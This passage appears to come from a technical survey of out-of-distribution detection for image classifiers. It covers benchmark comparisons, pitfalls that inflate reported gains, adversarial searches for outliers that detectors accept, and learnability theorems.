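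CIDER is a closer baseline for NPOS because it also forms tight clusters of features but uses no outliers. On near-OOD data, NPOS beat CIDER by 5.3 points on CIFAR-100 and trailed it by about one point on the other two tasks. On far-OOD data, NPOS beat it by 3.8 points on ImageNet-200. CIDER's results on ImageNet-200 varied by about 1.7 points between runs, so only the CIFAR-100 difference is clear.

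Real outliers do not guarantee a good detector either, because how a method uses its outliers can matter as much as where they come from. UDG, which picks outliers out of a mixed pool of images, correctly classified only 68.1% of ImageNet-200's ID images, compared with 86.4% for a plain classifier. Its near-OOD AUROC was also nine points lower.

### What the benchmark leaves out

OpenGAN is the only adversarial generator among the 40 methods in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, and it scored close to chance on CIFAR-10. The benchmark does not include Lee and colleagues' GAN, Fence GAN, OMASGAN, SEE-OoD or Yin and colleagues' maximin detector. It also leaves out the worst-case searches ACET, ATOM, DOE and DAL, and the diffusion-based Dream-OOD. OpenGAN's poor results are weak evidence about how well these methods work, since its generator is trained to imitate the ID data and they are designed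 for other purposes.

The full ImageNet task, with 1,000 classes, has no results for methods trained with synthetic or real outliers. VOS and NPOS needed more computing power than Zhang and colleagues had, and real outliers that did not overlap with the test sets were hard to find. The best near-OOD result on this task was 82.2%, compared with 76.0% for a plain classifier, and came from combining AugMix, which trains on blends of distorted ID images, with the ASH score. A new outlier method for large images should therefore have to beat this combination, not just a plain classifier.

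Another gap concerns familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. A detector for an animal classifier should accept a blurred photograph of a dog, because it still shows a dog. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected ID images to the full ImageNet test, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than ten points for most methods. Synthetic outliers close to the training data could make this problem worse by teaching the detector to reject anything slightly unusual, but that test did not include VOS or NPOS.

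*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, a more recent comparison by the developers of a competing method, argues that far-OOD tests, such as CIFAR-10 against textures, are unrealistic and that serious failures are more likely with unfamiliar members of a familiar category. In the paper's near-OOD tests, VOS gained little over a network trained without outliers. VOS also gained little in OpenOOD, but the two studies used networks and data too different for a direct comparison.

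### What can inflate a reported gain

A detector can look better than it is if its developers tune it on the outliers they later use to test it. One example is the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the ID classes. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* reproduced it with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, following the official code, which uses 1,000 house-number images to weight the network's layers. The detector had an AUROC of 99.3% on house numbers but only 79.6% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because SSD, a similar detector without this tuning, also fell from 98.9% to 78.0%, so faces may be harder to detect than house numbers.

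Overlap between training and test outliers can also inflate results, and the first version of OpenOOD had this flaw. To remove the overlap, Zhang and colleagues took the 800 ImageNet classes outside Tiny ImageNet and dropped 203 that were related to CIFAR's classes, leaving the 597 used above.

Test images can also contain artefacts that let a detector reject them regardless of what they show. Zhang and colleagues exclude two popular OOD sets, resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because the resizing left visible artefacts. They surveyed more than 100 papers and found that several still used problematic data of this kind, and that the choice of test sets varied from paper to paper.

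A pretrained image generator's training data may include the test classes, as Stable Diffusion's probably did in the tests of Dream-OOD and SynOE-OD. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much this inflates results. Retraining the generator without the test classes would be one way to measure it, but would be expensive.

Pretraining can improve OOD detection even without synthetic outliers, so a fair baseline should have access to similar pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues trained a single linear layer on top of DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled images, and found that this model beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier in all their OOD tests.

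When each method is trained only a few times, a lucky result can easily be mistaken for progress. The first version of OpenOOD reported a single run per method. In version 1.5, VOS scored 0.4 points worse on average than the energy baseline on CIFAR-10's far-OOD data, and each method had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. If the runs vary independently and follow a normal distribution, VOS would beat the baseline by at least a point in about one in seven comparisons of single runs.

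### Searching for outliers that a detector accepts

A fixed test set contains only some of the outliers a detector could encounter. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* introduces Evaluation-via-Generation, a protocol that uses synthetic outliers to test detectors rather than train them. It searches for the outliers that a given detector scores as most in-distribution.

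The search needs a space of images that are certain to be outliers. The protocol builds three such spaces from an OOD dataset:

- **Affine:** rotate, shift, stretch or slant a real outlier, which takes five numbers.
- **Colour:** change its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, which takes four.
- **GAN:** generate a new image with StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on the OOD dataset, from a code of 64 numbers.

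A house number is still a house number after any of these changes, so a CIFAR-10 detector should still reject it. The GAN here imitates outliers rather than ID data, so it becomes more useful as its imitations improve.

The search starts at a random point in the space and proposes a small random change at each step. It accepts the change if the detector's score becomes more in-distribution, and occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. After 2,000 steps, it keeps the most in-distribution image it found. Repeating this 5,000 times gives a set of difficult outliers. The search uses only the detector's score, so it works for detectors whose gradients are unavailable.

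The table gives AUROC in percent with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD data. "Pixel attack" means a search that changes each pixel value by at most 1% of the brightness range. CSI trains on distorted copies of ID images and uses no outliers. CEDA is Hein and colleagues' training method without ACET's search for worst-case outliers.

| Detector | Training outliers | Unaltered | Pixel attack | Affine | Colour | GAN |
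|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | none | 99.8 | 63.0 | 94.0 | 99.2 | 89.3 |
| Outlier exposure | real | 99.7 | 56.6 | 75.1 | 95.3 | 62.0 |
| CEDA | real | 98.7 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 91.2 | 43.5 |
| ACET | real, altered by an adversary | 96.6 | 90.5 | 75.3 | 86.8 | 42.5 |
| ATOM | real, selected and altered | 99.6 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 97.4 | 61.6 |

The detectors look almost equally good on unaltered house numbers, but their results differ more on house numbers generated by the search. Outlier exposure falls to 62.0% on the generated images, although this result covers only the worst image from each search.

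Comparing ACET with CEDA shows the effect of adversarial training. ACET is 21.5 points better than CEDA under the pixel attack and 11.7 points better on affine changes, but no better on the GAN's images. It is also no better on generated faces, where it scores 63.1% and CEDA scores 63.6%. Training the detector to reject outliers with slightly altered pixels evidently did not help it reject new outliers of the same kind.

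The pixel attack in this test is weaker than one that uses the detector's gradients. That probably explains why outlier exposure still scores 56.6% here, compared with 3.7% in Yin and colleagues' comparison.

CSI leads partly because its training includes distortions similar to the affine and colour changes. Its lead also depends on the OOD data. On generated faces, CSI scored 48.4%, while outlier exposure scored 73.6% and ATOM 77.1%. No detector was robust to every change.

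The protocol ranks the single worst case among the scores of 10,000 ID test images, with the most in-distribution first. For outlier exposure, the worst generated house number ranked around 1,774th. A threshold strict enough to reject it would also reject about 82% of the ID images. For CEDA the rank was zero, meaning the detector scored a generated house number as more in-distribution than every real CIFAR-10 test image.

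Some detectors failed on particular kinds of images. The Mahalanobis detector accepted pink and cyan images as in-distribution, and SSD repeatedly accepted photographs of blonde white women. Outliers that fooled one detector often fooled others with a similar design, but outlier exposure and CSI each detected the outliers that fooled the other. An adversary trained against one detector may therefore produce outliers that are less useful for a detector with a different design.

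Evaluation-via-Generation still requires someone to choose the OOD dataset, so a perfect score on house numbers and faces would not guarantee a perfect detector. The search also sometimes made StyleGAN2 produce images that looked like noise. The paper kept these images because they are still outliers, but they are not the realistic variations that the protocol is meant to explore. None of the detectors tested had trained on outliers from an image generator, so the results do not show whether such training would fix the detectors' failures.

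### Why no detector works against every alternative

Even a better detector would still fail on some distributions. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for any detector there is some other distribution on which it does no better than guessing, even if the detector has access to the exact ID distribution.

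The proof relies on the detector reducing each input to one number. Suppose half of the ID images show cats and half show dogs, and the detector's scores have the same distribution for both. A source that supplies only cat images differs from the ID data, but its scores have the same distribution. The detector therefore rejects equal shares of the cat-only images and the ID images at every threshold, so AUROC is 50%.

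The theorem assumes that different inputs can have the same score, at least for some range of scores that ID data produce. A score that compresses thousands of pixel values into one number will normally meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that the detector evaluates each input separately. A detector that evaluated a thousand inputs together could detect the absence of dogs.

Generated outliers cannot remove this limit, but the choice of generator can determine which outlier distributions the detector handles well. An ideal binary detector ranks inputs by $p_{\text{in}}/q$, where $q$ is the density of its training outliers. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, this ranking catches the largest possible share of outliers from $q$ at any given rate of false alarms, but this guarantee does not extend to outliers from other distributions.

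One objection is that a source of ordinary cat pictures would not normally be called OOD. Zhang and colleagues exclude such a source by definition, since they require OOD data to lie where the ID distribution has practically no probability. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also think it reasonable to assume that real pairs of datasets do not overlap. For example, one would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, however many samples one took.

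If the supports don't overlap, a detector that used the exact $p_{\text{in}}$ would be perfect, because $p_{\text{in}}$ is zero on every outlier and positive on ID data. On this view, models that assign house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images have estimated the density incorrectly. Generated outliers could help correct such errors by providing examples from regions where the density should be zero.

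A trained detector can still fail when the supports of the in-distribution (ID) and outlier distributions don't overlap. Its score is only an estimate, so some outliers can get the same scores as ID images, and the detector would do no better than chance on a source of such outliers. Evaluation-via-Generation found such sources for several detectors with a few thousand steps of random search.

If the supports overlap, no detector can be perfect, because the same input can come from either source. A detector that uses the exact $p_{\text{in}}$ may then do worse than one that uses the ratio $p_{\text{in}}/q$, provided that $q$ matches the real outliers. Training on good outliers can therefore help even when the ID data are well understood.

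### What can be learned from ID data alone

The previous theorem shows that for any fixed detector, there is a distribution on which it fails. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study whether a training algorithm given only ID samples can approach the best possible detector as the number of samples grows. The algorithm must succeed for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in some set. They show that whether this is possible depends on the set and on the class of detectors $h$ that the algorithm can choose from.

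Let $R^{\text{in}}$ be the error on ID data, $R^{\text{out}}$ the error on OOD data and $\alpha$ the share of OOD data met in use. The total error is $R^\alpha=(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}+\alpha R^{\text{out}}$. Fang and colleagues show that learning is possible only if

$$\inf_h R^\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

for every $\alpha$ and every pair of distributions in the set. The algorithm never sees OOD data, so it cannot adapt its detector to $\alpha$, and its expected error is a straight line in $\alpha$. It can match the best possible error everywhere only if that is a straight line too.

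The condition fails when the ID and OOD distributions overlap. If they are identical, for example, a detector that accepts everything has no ID error and one that rejects everything has no OOD error, so the right-hand side is zero. But at $\alpha=0.5$ every detector is wrong half the time. OOD detection is therefore not learnable if all pairs of distributions are possible, except in trivial cases where the algorithm has no real choice between accepting and rejecting.

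Ruling out overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility theorem for distributions with separate supports, under three conditions:

- For every input, the class contains a detector that rejects it.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, which means there is a limit to how many inputs its detectors can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.
- There is no limit to how many inputs a detector in the class can accept.

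A useful detector has to accept inputs it has never seen, or it would reject most new ID data. ID samples alone can't rule out that the OOD data lie among the unseen inputs it accepts.

For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues show that learning is possible with separate supports if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, since there are about $10^{7398}$ possible CIFAR-sized images. Given enough samples, an algorithm could accept only the images in its training set, because it would have seen nearly all the ID data. This is no use in practice, because the theorem allows an unrealistically large number of training samples.

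These results apply to methods that generate outliers from ID data alone, such as VOS or Lee and colleagues' GAN. The theory defines an algorithm as any rule that turns ID samples into a detector, which includes rules that generate outliers as an intermediate step. The generated outliers reflect an assumption about where the OOD data lie, for example just outside the known classes. They add no new information about those data, but they help the detector if the assumption is right.

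The theorems don't apply to SEE-OoD and outlier exposure because those methods train on real outliers. They also don't apply to Dream-OOD, because its image generator uses knowledge from other data. Even Lee and colleagues' experiments used some real outliers to choose settings.

Fang and colleagues also show that learning can succeed when there are only finitely many possible ID distributions and the available detectors meet a further condition. They argue that it can also succeed when OOD images clearly differ from ID images in both content and style. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. A follow-up by Fang, Li and Liu (2024), *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, adapts the theory to commonly used metrics and again presents both impossibility theorems and practical cases where those theorems may not apply.

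### How arbitrary are real outliers?

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that these theorems are too pessimistic about real data. They agree that separate supports are not enough for learning, and they strengthen that result by removing all limits on the class of detectors. But they show that modest further assumptions make learning possible.

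Learning can succeed in two ways. In uniform learning, a fixed number of ID samples is enough for every distribution in the set. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm always finishes with a good detector, but the number of samples it needs depends on the unknown distribution.

| Assumption about the data | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Separate supports | no | no |
| Supports more than a distance $\tau$ apart | yes | yes, if the ID support has bounded width |
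| Separate supports and a smooth ID or OOD density | yes | yes, if the ID support has bounded width |
| Separate supports and a convex ID support | no, in two or more dimensions | no, in two or more dimensions |
| Separate supports, a convex ID support and an ID density | yes | no, even with bounded width |

Their general rule is to accept an input only if the training samples rule out its being OOD. If the ID and OOD supports are more than $\tau$ apart, the detector accepts every input within $\tau$ of an ID sample. With $\tau=2$ and ID samples at 0 and 3 on a line, it accepts every point from −2 to 5. It never accepts an outlier, because all outliers are more than 2 units from the ID data. As samples accumulate, it wrongly rejects less of the ID data.

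This detector uses no synthetic outliers, so learning under this assumption doesn't require generating them. Outliers might still reduce the number of ID samples needed, which could otherwise be enormous. For example, if the ID data filled a 3,072-dimensional ball of radius $2\tau$, the detector would need at least $2^{3072}$ training images, or about $10^{925}$, to accept the whole ball. Real photographs vary in far fewer ways, so the actual number should be much smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

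Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties like these, and because tests use average cases rather than worst cases. Both explanations fit the evidence, since detectors that score above 99% on ordinary house numbers fail on house numbers chosen by a search.

The assumption of a gap is most plausible for far-OOD data, such as digits against animals, where detectors trained without outliers already do fairly well. It is less plausible for near-OOD data, such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Both datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, and photographs from the two can look very similar. The distance $\tau$ would then have to be small, and a smaller $\tau$ requires more training images to cover the same ID data.
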